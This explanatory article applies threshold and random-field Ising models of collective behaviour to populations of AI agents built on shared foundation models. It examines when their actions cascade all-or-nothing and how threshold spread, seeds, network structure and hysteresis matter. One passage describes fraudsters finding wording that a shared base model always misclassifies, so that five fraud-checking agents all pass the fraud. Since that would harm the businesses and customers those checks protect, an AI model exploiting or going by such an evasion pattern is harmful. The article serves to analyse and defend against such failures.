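# Shared foundation models, similar thresholds and the risk of all-or-nothing cascades

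## What is an adoption threshold, and why might shared AI models make thresholds alike?

A threshold model describes mathematically how an action spreads through a group when each member's choice depends on how many others have already acted. The usual examples are joining a riot, going on strike and withdrawing money from a shaky bank. Social scientists developed these models in the 1970s to explain human crowds. They have recently become relevant to software because organisations are starting to run many AI agents side by side, and many of those agents depend on the same few AI models. If agents that share a model also share the point at which they follow others, a population of them might not react to one disturbance but all act together in the next.

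### Models, agents and personas

A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, so it can continue almost any text it receives. It is the best-known kind of foundation model. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced that term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. They chose "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself and serves as the common base for many products.

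A language-model agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Australian Gradient Institute (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), describes the usual loop. The model produces a plan, the software carries out an action such as a web search or a payment, and the result goes back to the model as new text. The same model can process invoices in one company and debug code in another. Two such agents differ only in their tools, documents and written instructions. The part of the instructions that sets an agent's character or attitude is called its persona. A developer can use the same model to build one agent as a wary auditor and another as an eager salesperson.

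### Granovetter's rule

A threshold is the number or share of others who must have acted before a given agent acts. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gave the idea its standard form and derived thresholds from costs and benefits. The chance of arrest falls as a riot grows, so for each person there is a crowd size at which joining starts to seem worthwhile. A hothead would riot alone, while a respectable citizen may wait until 80 or 90 percent of the people in the square are rioting. Two people can have the same threshold for different reasons, which are not part of the model.

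The rule itself is short. Write F(x) for the share of the population whose threshold is at or below x. If a share x has acted so far, everyone with a threshold at or below x now has enough company, so the share acting at the next step is F(x). That new share goes back into F, and so on:

r(t+1) = F(r(t)),

where r(t) is the share that has acted by step t. If 60 percent of a crowd has joined after two steps, the total after the third step is the share of people with thresholds of 60 percent or less. The process stops at a share r for which F(r) = r, when everyone whose threshold the crowd has reached is already in it.

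Granovetter's example is a square with 100 people in it, one for each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and after a hundred steps everyone is rioting. The seed (p) is the share of agents that act at the start without any influence from others. Here it is the person with threshold 0, or 1 percent of the crowd. The others join through a cascade, a chain in which the action of some agents causes others to act.

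If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody will join a lone rioter. In the notation above, F(1%) = 1%, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Harris and Topaz (2026) give a smaller pair of cases in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, both with an average threshold of 4.5. When ten agents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, all ten end up acting. When five have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, only the first five act, because the rest each need nine others to act first. Macy and Evtushenko, who later revised the model, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest in an action to how that interest is distributed, and these examples show why the shift mattered.

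Granovetter used his two crowds to warn that seeing everyone act tells an observer very little about the individuals. The crowds differ by a single person, yet a newspaper would report the first as a mob of radicals and the second as one troublemaker among solid citizens. In the first crowd, where everyone riots, no two people have the same threshold. Likewise, an observer who sees a hundred AI agents do the same thing can't conclude that the agents must be alike.

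The full riot is also fragile. Granovetter imagined a city in which thresholds have this same even distribution and crowds of 100 form by chance. In 37 percent of such crowds, nobody has threshold 0, so nobody riots. In another 14 percent, exactly one person has threshold 0 and nobody has threshold 1, so that person riots alone. A little over half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that exactly matched the city's distribution.

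### Agents that see only their neighbours

All this assumes that everyone sees everyone else. Granovetter relaxed the assumption by letting friends count for more than strangers. If everyone counts equally, someone with a threshold of 50 percent stays out when 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting. But if 20 of the crowd are this person's friends, 15 of those friends are among the rioters, and each friend counts double, the person perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins.

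If agents respond only to their neighbours, each compares its threshold with the share of those neighbours who have acted. The outcome then depends on who neighbours whom as well as on F. When Granovetter's group simulated the crowd with thresholds 0 to 99 and added friendships, the most common result under most of the settings they tried was a single rioter. The whole crowd riots only if each person's joining triggers the next, and even mild favouritism towards friends disrupts that sequence.

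Whether an action spreads also depends on the number of connections. Harris and Topaz describe a "cascade window" from earlier work on random networks, a middle range of connectivity in which a single adopter can lead the whole population to adopt. Below that range the action has no path through the population, and above it one adopter is too small a share of anyone's connections to push them past their threshold.

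Designers choose how AI agents are connected. Reid and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a central agent hands out tasks and collects the results, and the agents that receive the tasks generally do not see the whole job. In another arrangement, a "swarm" of agents exchanges messages in all directions. A crowd in a square is much more like the swarm, so a threshold result for one arrangement may not apply to the other.

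### The worry, as four claims

The fear about shared models fits into a short argument:

1. Differences between thresholds damp cascades, because some agents hold out when others give way.
2. Agents that run on the same model have the same threshold, or nearly the same.
3. A few models serve most agents.
4. Populations of AI agents will therefore act all together or not at all.

In the extreme case, all agents have the same threshold. Suppose there are 100 agents, each with a threshold of 25. If something outside the group prompts 24 of them to act, the other 76 see 24 acting and do nothing. If it prompts 25, the other 75 all act at the next step. The tipping seed, the smallest seed from which action spreads to most of the population, is therefore 25. The outcome is all-or-nothing because action either stops at the initial seed or spreads to all 100 agents.

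But the same example casts doubt on the opening claim. Without an outside push, the hundred identical agents never move, whereas Granovetter's crowd, with thresholds spread as evenly as possible, goes from one broken window to a general riot. Differences between agents can supply early movers as well as holdouts, so the claim can be true only under certain conditions. Experimenters also have to test whether agents that share a model share a threshold, because nobody writes a threshold into a language model as a number. They infer it from how often an agent acts when shown that few, some or many others have acted, and two agents with different personas or documents may well respond differently.

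Researchers have made parts of this argument for several years, usually without mentioning thresholds. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues used the term "homogenization" to describe how almost all of the best language systems had become adaptations of a few models, such as BERT, an early language model from Google. An improvement in one of those models could benefit every system built from it, and a defect could harm them all. Bommasani's group called this a single point of failure.

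Hammond and colleagues (2025) applied this point to agents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They expected many agents to run on a small number of similar models, because few organisations can afford to train a leading one, and so to share failure modes, security holes and biases. They added that models from different companies may also be similar because the companies train on overlapping data. However, they noted that new developers had just produced cheaper models that matched the best.

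Reid and colleagues gave the name "monoculture collapse" to cases in which agents built on the same or similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. They consider a single base model for all the agents in a system to be the status quo, because making agents different takes resources and gives up the convenience of standardisation.

All three of these warnings are about shared flaws, which are wrong responses to some input, whereas a threshold is a response to what other agents have done. It seems plausible that a model that gives agents the same flaws also makes their thresholds somewhat more alike, but that needs its own evidence.

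### Cascades and common causes

In one scenario that Reid and colleagues invented for their report, a manufacturer uses a team of agents to run its supply chain. The forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K. The procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory around them, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. This is a cascade because each later agent goes wrong as a result of an earlier agent's error. Each of these later agents has a threshold of one, meaning that one agent going wrong before it is enough. This could happen even if the agents ran on different models.

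In the second, five agents that check transactions for fraud are all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model always misclassifies, and all five agents let the transactions through. This is a common-cause failure, in which many agents act wrongly at once because of the same input or flaw, without influencing one another. Reid and colleagues make the same distinction between monoculture collapse, which comes from the system's specification, and "conformity bias", in which agents talk one another into an error.

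The two failures need different remedies. If the manufacturer had given each agent its own copy of the sales data and kept the agents from relying on one another's output, the bad forecast would probably have stopped at the forecaster. Isolation would not help the fraud team, because its five agents share a model and would miss the scheme even if they worked separately. A different model in one of those five roles might catch it. At the manufacturer, a different model in the logistics role would quite possibly still have trusted the forecast and booked the trucks.

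The two are hard to tell apart from outside, since in both nearly every agent ends up doing the same wrong thing. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, a later explainer on monoculture collapse, adds that a human operator may not notice a failure at all, because several agents checked the work and agreed, so the system appears to have done its job. The conclusion that agents will "act all together" therefore covers two different events. Threshold models describe the one in which agents set one another off, while most research on shared models is about the other.

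### How concentrated the use of models is

The claim that a few models serve most agents is the easiest of the four to check, and the best recent count partly supports it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates for their autonomy, public availability and either wide interest or an important developer. It found that nearly all of the 30 rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

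"Nearly all" is a slight overstatement. Five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China, and Staufer and colleagues note that Chinese developers run their own models. Nine of the 30 let the customer choose between providers, so two copies of the same product may use different models. The index also counts products rather than use, so a very popular agent counts as much as an obscure one. A model family such as GPT includes many versions, so a shared brand name does not guarantee that agents behave alike, as the argument about thresholds requires.

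Evidence from inside companies partly supports this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines 20 case studies with a survey of deployed agents. Teams in 17 of the case studies used closed models, and ten teams specifically named Claude or an OpenAI model. But 59 percent of the deployed agents in the survey coordinate several models. Teams do this partly to save money, since a simple subtask does not need an expensive model. A new model version can also break an agent tuned to the old one, so some teams run both versions. Two agents that rely on the same supplier may therefore use different generations of its models.

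The market may also have become less concentrated since the index closed. Tunguz (2026), an investor, looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many different models. In one week of 2026, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, handled 69.1 percent of the volume that he could assign to a named model, and the lead was split among Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and many others. He cautions that OpenRouter is not the whole AI economy, and its customers are the developers most inclined to shop around, so its traffic is probably more varied than traffic elsewhere. The figure is still a reason to limit the concentration claim to leading agent products at the end of 2025. A cascade would depend on how much work agents do on each model, and there is no comparably careful count of that.

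## Does a wide spread of thresholds stop cascades or help them start?

The argument about shared models starts from the claim that differences between agents' thresholds damp cascades. In threshold models, this is true for some seeds and false for others. If all agents have the same threshold, the tipping seed equals that threshold, as with the hundred agents that each waited for 25 others.

Now suppose half the agents have a threshold of 10 percent and the other half have a threshold of 80 percent, so the average is 45 percent. The seed is drawn evenly from both halves. A seed of 10 percent brings in the rest of the low-threshold half, which takes the total to 55 percent, and the process stops there. If everyone's threshold were 45 percent, the same seed would stay at 10 percent. With a seed of 45 percent, the identical agents would all act, but the mixed population would reach only 72.5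 percent, because all the remaining agents have a threshold of 80 percent. The mixed population needs a seed of 60 percent for everyone to act.

### Granovetter's jump

Granovetter also worked through a less artificial case than two sharply divided halves. In it, the thresholds of 100 people follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. He kept the mean fixed and varied only the threshold spread, σ, which is the standard deviation of the thresholds. There is no outside seed, so the riot starts with the people whose thresholds are zero or below, who riot unprompted.

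As σ rises from zero, the final number of rioters gradually increases to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a σ of about 12.2. After that, a wider spread slowly reduces the number, to about 90 when σ is 50. It approaches 50 as σ grows without limit, because half the crowd would then riot alone and the other half would never riot. At the critical point, only about two people in the hundred start unprompted, and a change in σ too small for an observer to notice determines whether four others join them or almost everyone does.

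This happens because of where the curve F(x), the share of people with thresholds at or below x, crosses the diagonal on which F(x) equals x. Starting from zero, the riot stops at the first point where the curve crosses the diagonal from above. When σ is small there are three crossings, one near the bottom, one in the middle and one near 100. A larger σ lifts the lower tail of the curve, which brings the bottom and middle crossings closer together. At 12.2 they merge into a single point where the curve touches the diagonal. Above 12.2 both disappear, so the riot grows until nearly everyone has joined. Granovetter admitted that he could find no sociological explanation for this mathematical result.

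Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, identify a different problem on each side of the jump. Groups with too little variety have a "start-up problem" because they lack instigators, while groups with too much have a "follow-up problem" because too many members are diehards whom others cannot influence. Macy and Evtushenko also reran the critical case with 100 groups of 100 people, drawing thresholds at random from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 25 and a σ of 12.2. Nearly everyone joined in a quarter of the groups, and the cascade failed in the rest. Average participation was still about 26 percent in groups of 1,000. But when they let people err occasionally, acting slightly too early or too late about 3 percent of the time on average, every group of 100 reached full participation within about 25 steps. Evidently, a few accidental early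 movers can start a cascade, just as a few people with low thresholds can.

### How small a seed is enough

Granovetter's crowd supplies its own instigators. To see what an outside push does, take a large population with normally distributed thresholds and a mean of 0.4, so that the typical agent waits for 40 percent of the others. The seed p acts first and the remaining 1 − p follow the usual rule, so action stops at a level x where

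x = p + (1 − p)F(x).

Suppose σ is 0.10 and the seed is 25 percent. About 7 percent of the other agents have thresholds of 25 percent or lower, so they join and the total rises to 30 percent. It then rises to 37, 53 and 93 percent, and after that nearly everyone has acted. With a seed of 15 percent, fewer than 1 percent of the others join at the first step, and the process stops at 15.6 percent.

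The dividing line between these two cases comes from solving the equation for the seed:

p = (x − F(x)) / (1 − F(x)).

This is the seed that would hold action steady at level x. As x rises from zero, the required seed climbs to a peak and then falls. The peak is the tipping seed, because with any larger seed action cannot settle at a low level. For σ = 0.10, the peak is at x = 24.7 percent, where F(x) is 6.3 percent, so p = 0.184/0.937, or 19.6 percent.

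The same calculation for other values of σ, always with a mean of 0.4, gives these results:

| Threshold spread σ | Tipping seed | Final share just below the tipping seed | Final share just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 28.5% | 30.7% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 19.6% | 24.7% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.1% | 17.4% | 99.9% |

Every increase in σ makes the cascade easier to start but, over this range, barely makes it less complete. The gap between the two outcomes grows from 60 percentage points to more than 80. So a fairly diverse population can still have all-or-nothing outcomes, and a much smaller disturbance can trigger them.

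Close to the tipping seed, a cascade can also appear to have stalled for many steps before it takes off. With σ = 0.10 and a seed of 20 percent, just above the tipping seed, only 31 percent of the population has acted after 15 steps, but practically everyone has after 19. Over the first seven steps, the share of the population joining at each step falls from 1.8 percent to about 0.3 percent, so an operator who watched only those steps could easily conclude that the cascade was nearly over.

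### When the jump disappears

If σ keeps growing, the jump eventually disappears, and the slope of F explains why. Suppose action has settled at some level and a few extra agents, a small share ε of the population, then act. They push the total past the thresholds of some others, who act too. The slope of F at that level measures how densely thresholds are packed there, so these newcomers make up a share (1 − p) × slope × ε of the population. If (1 − p) × slope is greater than 1, each round of newcomers is larger than the last and action keeps spreading, while if it is less than 1, the rounds shrink and the process dies down.

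When thresholds are normally distributed, F is steepest at the mean, where its slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.399/σ. At σ = 0.10 that slope is about 4, so when the seed is small, one extra agent in the middle of the cascade tips about four more. Once σ exceeds about 0.40, the slope is below 1 everywhere, so the curve p + (1 − p)F(x) can cross the diagonal only once. Each seed then leads to a single final level, which changes smoothly as the seed grows.

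With a mean threshold of 0.4, the tipping seed falls to zero when σ reaches about 0.24. Above that value, the agents with the lowest thresholds set off a nearly complete cascade by themselves, as in Granovetter's crowd. Jumps can still occur when σ is between 0.24 and 0.40. With a mean of 0.5 and a σ of 0.30, for example, the final share jumps from 30 percent to 93 percent when the seed passes about 6 percent. Only a σ of about 0.40 or more rules out a jump for every mean.

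A spread of thresholds wide enough to prevent a sudden jump can still produce a mass reaction. With a mean of 0.4 and a σ of 0.40, about 16 percent of the agents have thresholds below zero and act without provocation. Another 7 percent have thresholds above 1 and never act. The cascade from the first group brings the total to about 89 percent without any seed.

The result also requires the extreme agents. If every threshold lay between 0 and 1, the slope of F could not be below 1 everywhere, because F would have to rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1. The slope condition holds in the normal example only because nearly a quarter of the agents ignore the others.

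### Agents that a single neighbour can move

In all these calculations each agent responds to the whole population. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied agents that respond only to their neighbours, and asked when a single active agent can set off a cascade across a very large network. At the start an agent can have at most one active neighbour, because the seed is tiny and its contacts are scattered. Watts calls an agent vulnerable if one active neighbour is enough to activate it. An agent with k neighbours is vulnerable if its threshold is at or below 1/k, the share of its neighbours that are active, and this has probability F(1/k).

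The next step is to count how exposure multiplies. Let d(k) be the share of agents with k neighbours and z the average number of neighbours. Follow a link from an agent that has just acted. Agents with many neighbours are at the end of more links, so the chance of arriving at one with k neighbours is k·d(k)/z. That agent acts with probability F(1/k), and if it does, it exposes its k − 1 other neighbours. The average number of further exposures that each exposure produces is

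κ = (1/z) × the sum over k of k(k − 1) d(k) F(1/k).

κ works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If κ is below 1, the vulnerable agents form small, separate clusters, and the action dies out within one of them. If κ is above 1, they form a connected cluster that extends through the network, and a single seed has some chance of setting off a cascade that reaches a sizeable part of the network.

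A wider spread of thresholds can help a cascade start even when the average threshold stays the same. Suppose every agent has ten neighbours and a threshold of 0.18. One active neighbour is a fraction of only 0.10, so nobody is vulnerable, κ is 0 and a single seed activates no one else. Now lower the threshold of one agent in six to 0.08 and raise everyone else's to 0.20, which leaves the average at 0.18. One agent in six is now vulnerable, and each one that acts exposes nine others, so κ is 9/6, or 1.5. A single seed can now start a chain among the vulnerable agents. The rest need only two active neighbours, and they join as the chain spreads.

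Watts also reached the general conclusion that more varied thresholds make a network more vulnerable to large cascades. Variation in the number of neighbours makes the network more stable, so "diversity" is too loose a word for either finding. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) added a mechanism by which active agents persuade their neighbours, and a wider spread of adoption thresholds also gave rise to large cascades in that model.

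Watts also found that the distribution of cascade sizes differs between sparse and dense networks. When connections are few, cascades come in all sizes, with larger ones increasingly rare. When connections are many, cascades are either small or enormous, with little in between. Most agents in a dense network have too many neighbours for one of them to make a difference, so nearly every disturbance soon stops. The rare one that keeps going has many links along which to spread. Watts considered this the more extreme form of instability and the harder one to foresee, because an enormous cascade can follow a long run of harmless disturbances without warning.

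Watts's condition applies only to tiny seeds. Whitney (2009), in *A Dynamic Model Of Cascades On Random Networks With A Threshold Rule*, simulated larger seeds in networks where all agents have the same threshold. One network had 4,500 agents with an average of 11.5 neighbours each, and a single active neighbour could activate only agents with four or fewer neighbours. Under Watts's theory, a tiny seed cannot start a large cascade in such a network. Whitney found that a seed of about 215 agents set off the whole network in perhaps a fifth of his runs, while slightly smaller seeds never did and slightly larger ones always did. In general, the range of seed sizes over which the outcome changed from never to always was no more than about a tenth of the critical seed size. Some cascades near this point shrank almost to nothing before they exploded, which Whitney called the "near death" phenomenon.

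A seed of 215 agents is just under 5 percent of Whitney's network, although the shared threshold must have been between 20 and 25 percent. That seed would have moved nobody if every agent had watched the whole population, but each agent watched only its neighbours. An agent with four neighbours needed one of them to act, an agent with twelve needed three, and some agents happened to have several members of the seed next to them. A smaller seed can therefore start a cascade among identical agents when they watch only their neighbours than when they watch everyone. The response was still close to all-or-nothing, with about 90 percent of the network acting once a cascade took hold.

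Real adoption does not always follow Watts's route. In *Local cascades induced global contagion*, Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues (2016) tracked purchases of call credit on Skype, the internet telephone service, for 89 months. They defined each buyer's threshold as the share of that person's contacts who had bought credit earlier. The thresholds varied widely around an average of 0.19, with many low values and a long tail of high ones. But people who bought after a single contact had done so mattered only locally. People with no earlier buyer among their contacts started buying at a roughly constant rate, and growth across the network came mainly from people who followed several contacts. In seven years the paid service reached fewer than 6 percent of active users.

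To reproduce such slow growth, Karsai and colleagues had to assume that many users would never buy. When this immune share reached about 80 percent in their model, adoption changed from rapid cascades to gradual growth. This is good evidence that holdouts damp cascades, but they have to be very numerous. The measured thresholds are less reliable, because they exist only for people who bought, and someone who put off buying for a year will seem harder to persuade than they were.

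### What wider spread does to larger seeds

Karampourniotis, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2015) tested spread against seed size most directly, in *The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators*. They drew thresholds from a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1, so every cascade had to start from the seed. They fixed the mean at 0.5 and raised σ from 0, where all thresholds are identical, to 0.288, where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They ran the model on artificial random networks of 10,000 agents, a high-school friendship network and a Facebook network of about 4,000 people.

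With a small seed, a wider spread of thresholds always produced a larger cascade. In the Facebook network, the action spread much further from a seed of 20 percent when σ was 0.20 than when all thresholds were identical. With a large seed, the final share rose and fell as σ changed, with a peak at a particular σ for each seed. Karampourniotis and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Extra agents with low thresholds help a small seed a great deal, but a large seed would have activated most of them anyway, so extra agents with high thresholds do more to obstruct it.

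Part of the pattern comes from their choice of 0.5 as the mean threshold. An agent with ten neighbours needs five of them to act first if its threshold is exactly 0.5, and six if its threshold is slightly higher. Even a tiny spread in thresholds puts about half of the agents above 0.5, so with seeds of 25 percent or more the cascades shrank abruptly as soon as σ rose above zero. Karampourniotis and colleagues point out this effect, which is a reason not to read the sudden drop as evidence that a little diversity greatly limits cascades.

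They also found that the tipping seed falls as σ rises and disappears beyond a certain spread. To find where it disappears, they added agents to the seed one at a time and recorded the largest increase in the cascade that any single addition caused. At a true tipping point, one more agent tips the same fraction of the network however large the network is. This happened at σ = 0 and σ = 0.24. At σ = 0.26 the fraction shrank as the network grew, so the tipping point must disappear somewhere between 0.24 and 0.26.

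That is well below the 0.40 of the earlier calculation, but the two figures are consistent. In this model, the cut-off at 0 and 1 prevents σ from exceeding 0.288, so 0.25 is already close to the maximum. Limited vision also helps to remove the jump. An agent with about ten neighbours sees only a small sample of the population, and chance variation in that sample makes it act somewhat earlier or later than its threshold alone would imply, which smooths the population's response.

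When thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Karampourniotis and colleagues give an exact formula for the outcome on random networks. With an average of ten neighbours, a seed of 1 percent leads to a final share of about 10 percent, and seeds of 5, 15 and 25 percent lead to about 38, 69 and 83 percent. Enlarging the seed therefore brings diminishing returns. This is the clearest case in which diversity makes the response gradual rather than sudden, as the argument about shared models expects. But the diversity here is close to the greatest possible, and a seed of 5 percent still produces a cascade more than seven times its size. If all the agents had a threshold of 0.5, a seed of that size would hardly spread.

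### The supply of low thresholds

Two populations can have the same mean threshold and the same σ, the measure of diversity used so far, and still behave in opposite ways. In the earlier network, where every agent has ten neighbours, one population could have half its agents at a threshold of 0.18 and half at 0.42. Another could have a fifth at 0.06 and the rest at 0.36. Both have a mean of 0.30 and a σ of 0.12. No agent in the first population is vulnerable to a single neighbour, so κ is 0. A fifth of the agents in the second are vulnerable, so κ is 1.8. Widening the first population's thresholds to 0.12 and 0.48 raises its σ to 0.18 but still leaves no agent vulnerable.

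Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026) generalize this point in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*. They studied Watts's condition for a family of threshold distributions with the same mean but different shapes near zero. The share of agents with thresholds below a small value x is proportional to x raised to a power α, so a larger α means fewer agents with thresholds close to zero.

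The effect of adding connections depends on α. More neighbours give each agent more others to influence, but also make each neighbour a smaller share of what an agent sees. In well-connected random networks, κ changes in proportion to z^(1 − α), where z is the average number of neighbours. If α is 0.5, doubling z multiplies κ by about 1.4, so a tiny seed can always start a cascade in a sufficiently dense network. If α is 2, doubling z halves κ, and a tiny seed cannot start a cascade once the network is dense enough. The dividing line is α = 1, where the two effects cancel and κ settles at a fixed value.

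For a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1, that fixed value is the density of thresholds at zero. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal conclude that the outcome depends on this density rather than on the width of the distribution itself. This explains why the outcome so often seemed to depend on σ. Widening a bell curve around a fixed mean pushes more of its lower tail towards zero, so the number of low thresholds rises with the width. If the shape also changes, one can rise without the other.

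The two researchers set out the limits of the result. It covers only whether a vanishingly small seed can start a large cascade, not how likely a particular seed is to do so or how large the cascade will become. It also assumes that an agent's threshold is unrelated to how many neighbours it has. That could easily be false in a system of AI agents, for instance if the coordinating agent, which is connected to all the others, has more cautious instructions than the rest.

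For agents that share a model, these findings divide the opening claim into two parts, one about how easily a cascade starts and one about how far it spreads. If sharing a model narrows the spread of thresholds around a moderate average, it removes the agents with the lowest thresholds, so a small seed is less likely to set off a cascade. It also removes the agents with the highest thresholds, so a cascade that does start spreads to more of the group. This holds at least when the disturbance starts with a few agents and does not affect all of them at once.

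The qualification about a moderate average matters because, in the network with ten neighbours each, a shared threshold of 0.08 would make every agent vulnerable and raise κ to 9, and one active agent could then be enough to move them all. With identical agents, whether a small disturbance can spread depends on where the shared threshold lies. To reduce the risk from small disturbances, a developer would do better to look for the few agents that act on a single neighbour's example than to measure how much the cautious majority differ.

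## What happens when one event pushes every agent at once?

A seed moves a few agents, and the others react to them. But many disturbances reach everyone together. When a bank's share price falls, all its depositors see the fall, and each now needs to see fewer others withdrawing before doing the same. This is a common shift, a change that moves all agents' thresholds in the same direction at once. The depositors still watch one another, so imitation adds to the effect of the news.

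### A model borrowed from magnets

The random-field Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets, describes this situation. It treats a magnet as many small regions that each point up or down. Neighbouring regions pull each other into alignment, an external magnetic field pushes all regions equally, and impurities give each region its own fixed bias. In *Hysteresis and hierarchies*, Sethna, Dahmen and colleagues (1993) started with every region pointing down, slowly raised the external field and tracked how the regions flipped.

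Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, reviewed attempts to apply the model to people. The regions become agents that choose whether to act. Each agent has its own inclination a, feels a common pressure H, and imitates the others with strength J. If a share x of the population is acting, an agent acts when

a + H + J(2x − 1) > 0.

The term 2x − 1 runs from −1, when nobody is acting, to +1, when everybody is. Solving for x gives the agent's threshold:

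T = 1/2 − (a + H)/(2J).

Bouchaud points out that Granovetter's rule is the special case in which the common pressure, H, stays fixed. Raising H lowers every agent's threshold by the same amount. Agents in this model also stop acting if the share of agents acting falls back below their threshold.

### One avalanche or many small ones

Physicists call the standard deviation of the inclinations the disorder. If the inclinations follow a normal distribution and every agent responds to the whole population, Sethna and colleagues' condition for a sudden jump is

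disorder < √(2/π) × J, or about 0.80 J.

Dividing the disorder by 2J gives the threshold spread σ, so the condition becomes σ < 0.40. This is the same limit that the slope of F gave for seeds. Bouchaud's review puts the limit at half this value, but his equation for the critical point gives the same limit as Sethna and colleagues' work.

An avalanche in this model is a chain of flips that starts and finishes while the outside pressure stays practically constant. *Random-Field Ising Models of Hysteresis*, by Sethna, Dahmen and Perković, says that below the critical disorder, a single avalanche flips a share of the system that does not shrink towards zero as the system grows. Above it, every avalanche stays small compared with a large system, and the total rises smoothly.

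Solving x = F(x) gives the size of the jump. Suppose thresholds are normally distributed, there is no seed, and rising pressure slowly lowers the mean threshold while σ stays the same. The last column of the table shows what happens if the pressure later eases and the mean rises again.

| Threshold spread σ | Mean threshold at which action jumps | Share acting just before | Share acting just after | Mean threshold at which action collapses again |
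|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 21.4% | 4.8% | 100% | 78.6% |
| 0.20 | 35.5% | 12.0% | 99.9% | 64.5% |
| 0.30 | 45.2% | 22.5% | 95.2% | 54.8% |
| 0.45 | no jump | – | – | – |

Identical agents hold out longest, because none moves until the pressure is strong enough to move each one alone, and then they all act together. When thresholds vary more, the jump comes under less pressure but is smaller. Bouchaud gives the example of identical households deciding whether to install solar heating. They wait until the cost of switching has fallen to zero, although they would have gained by switching together much earlier.

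A population can overreact even when its thresholds vary too much for an all-or-nothing cascade. With σ at 0.45, a fall in the mean threshold from 50.5 to 49.5 percent raises the share acting from 46 to 54 percent, because agents imitate one another.

Sethna and colleagues also worked out how large the avalanches are. Let n be the average number of others that one flip tips at the current pressure. When n is below 1, the probability that an avalanche contains exactly s agents is

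P(s) = (ns)^(s−1) × e^(−ns) / s!

For an avalanche to contain exactly s agents, exactly s − 1 agents besides the first must have thresholds in the narrow range that s flips cover. Those thresholds must also be spaced so that the avalanche doesn't stop before reaching them all, which has a probability of 1/s. With n at 0.5, an avalanche contains two agents on average, and 61 percent of avalanches stop at the first agent. With n at 0.9, the average is ten, but 41 percent still stop at the first agent. At 0.99, the average is 100, although about half of all avalanches contain only one or two agents. An operator who judged the danger by the typical avalanche would therefore notice very little as the population approached a jump.

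Agents that see only a few others need less variety to avoid a sudden jump. In *Disorder-Induced Critical Phenomena in Hysteresis*, Perković, Dahmen and Sethna simulated three-dimensional grids of up to a billion regions, each responding to six neighbours. The jump disappeared once the variation among regions exceeded 2.16 times the pull of one neighbour. That is 0.36 times the combined pull of all six, less than half of the 0.80 needed when everyone responds to everyone. The critical σ for thresholds falls correspondingly from 0.40 to 0.18. On tree-shaped networks, according to Bouchaud, a jump requires at least four neighbours per agent. A chain of agents, each responding only to the ones before and after it, would therefore change gradually under slowly rising pressure, provided their inclinations vary.

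### Why the way back is longer

With σ at 0.10, almost everyone starts to act when the mean threshold falls to 21.4 percent. If the mean then rises again, they keep acting until it reaches 78.6 percent, because each agent sees almost all the others acting. Between those two values, the population can settle with almost nobody or almost everybody acting, depending on where it started. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

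Bouchaud uses hysteresis to explain how trust collapses. He argues that after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, banks stopped lending because all the other banks had stopped. In his model, confidence then returns only when the underlying news is much better than it was just before the crash. For the operator of a group of AI agents, hysteresis would mean that removing the trigger might not stop the agents. This applies only to actions that agents can reverse and that they keep reconsidering in light of what others do, so it does not apply to a payment that has already gone out.

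In the model where every agent responds to every other, hysteresis disappears above the critical disorder. Dahmen and Sethna warn in *Hysteresis, Avalanches, and Disorder Induced Critical Scaling* that this results from that simplifying assumption. A related version of the model and simulations on grids both show hysteresis at every level of disorder. A population that responds smoothly may therefore still be slow to calm down.

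### Births, phones and applause

Michard and Bouchaud (2005), in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, looked for signs of these effects in birth rates in 12 European countries from 1950 to 2000, the number of mobile phones in five European countries from 1994 to 2003, and recordings of applause at concerts in a Paris studio. In each case the speed of change rose to a peak and fell again, and they measured the peak's height h and width w.

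Without imitation, a change that takes half as long must be twice as fast at its peak, so the peak's height h is proportional to 1/w, where w is its width. Imitation changes this relationship near the critical point. When the imitation strength J is below its critical value by a small amount ε, the height grows in proportion to 1/ε and the width shrinks in proportion to ε^(3/2). The height is then proportional to w^(−2/3), so halving the width multiplies the height by only about 1.6. This prediction is useful because it does not depend on the exact distribution of inclinations, which nobody had measured.

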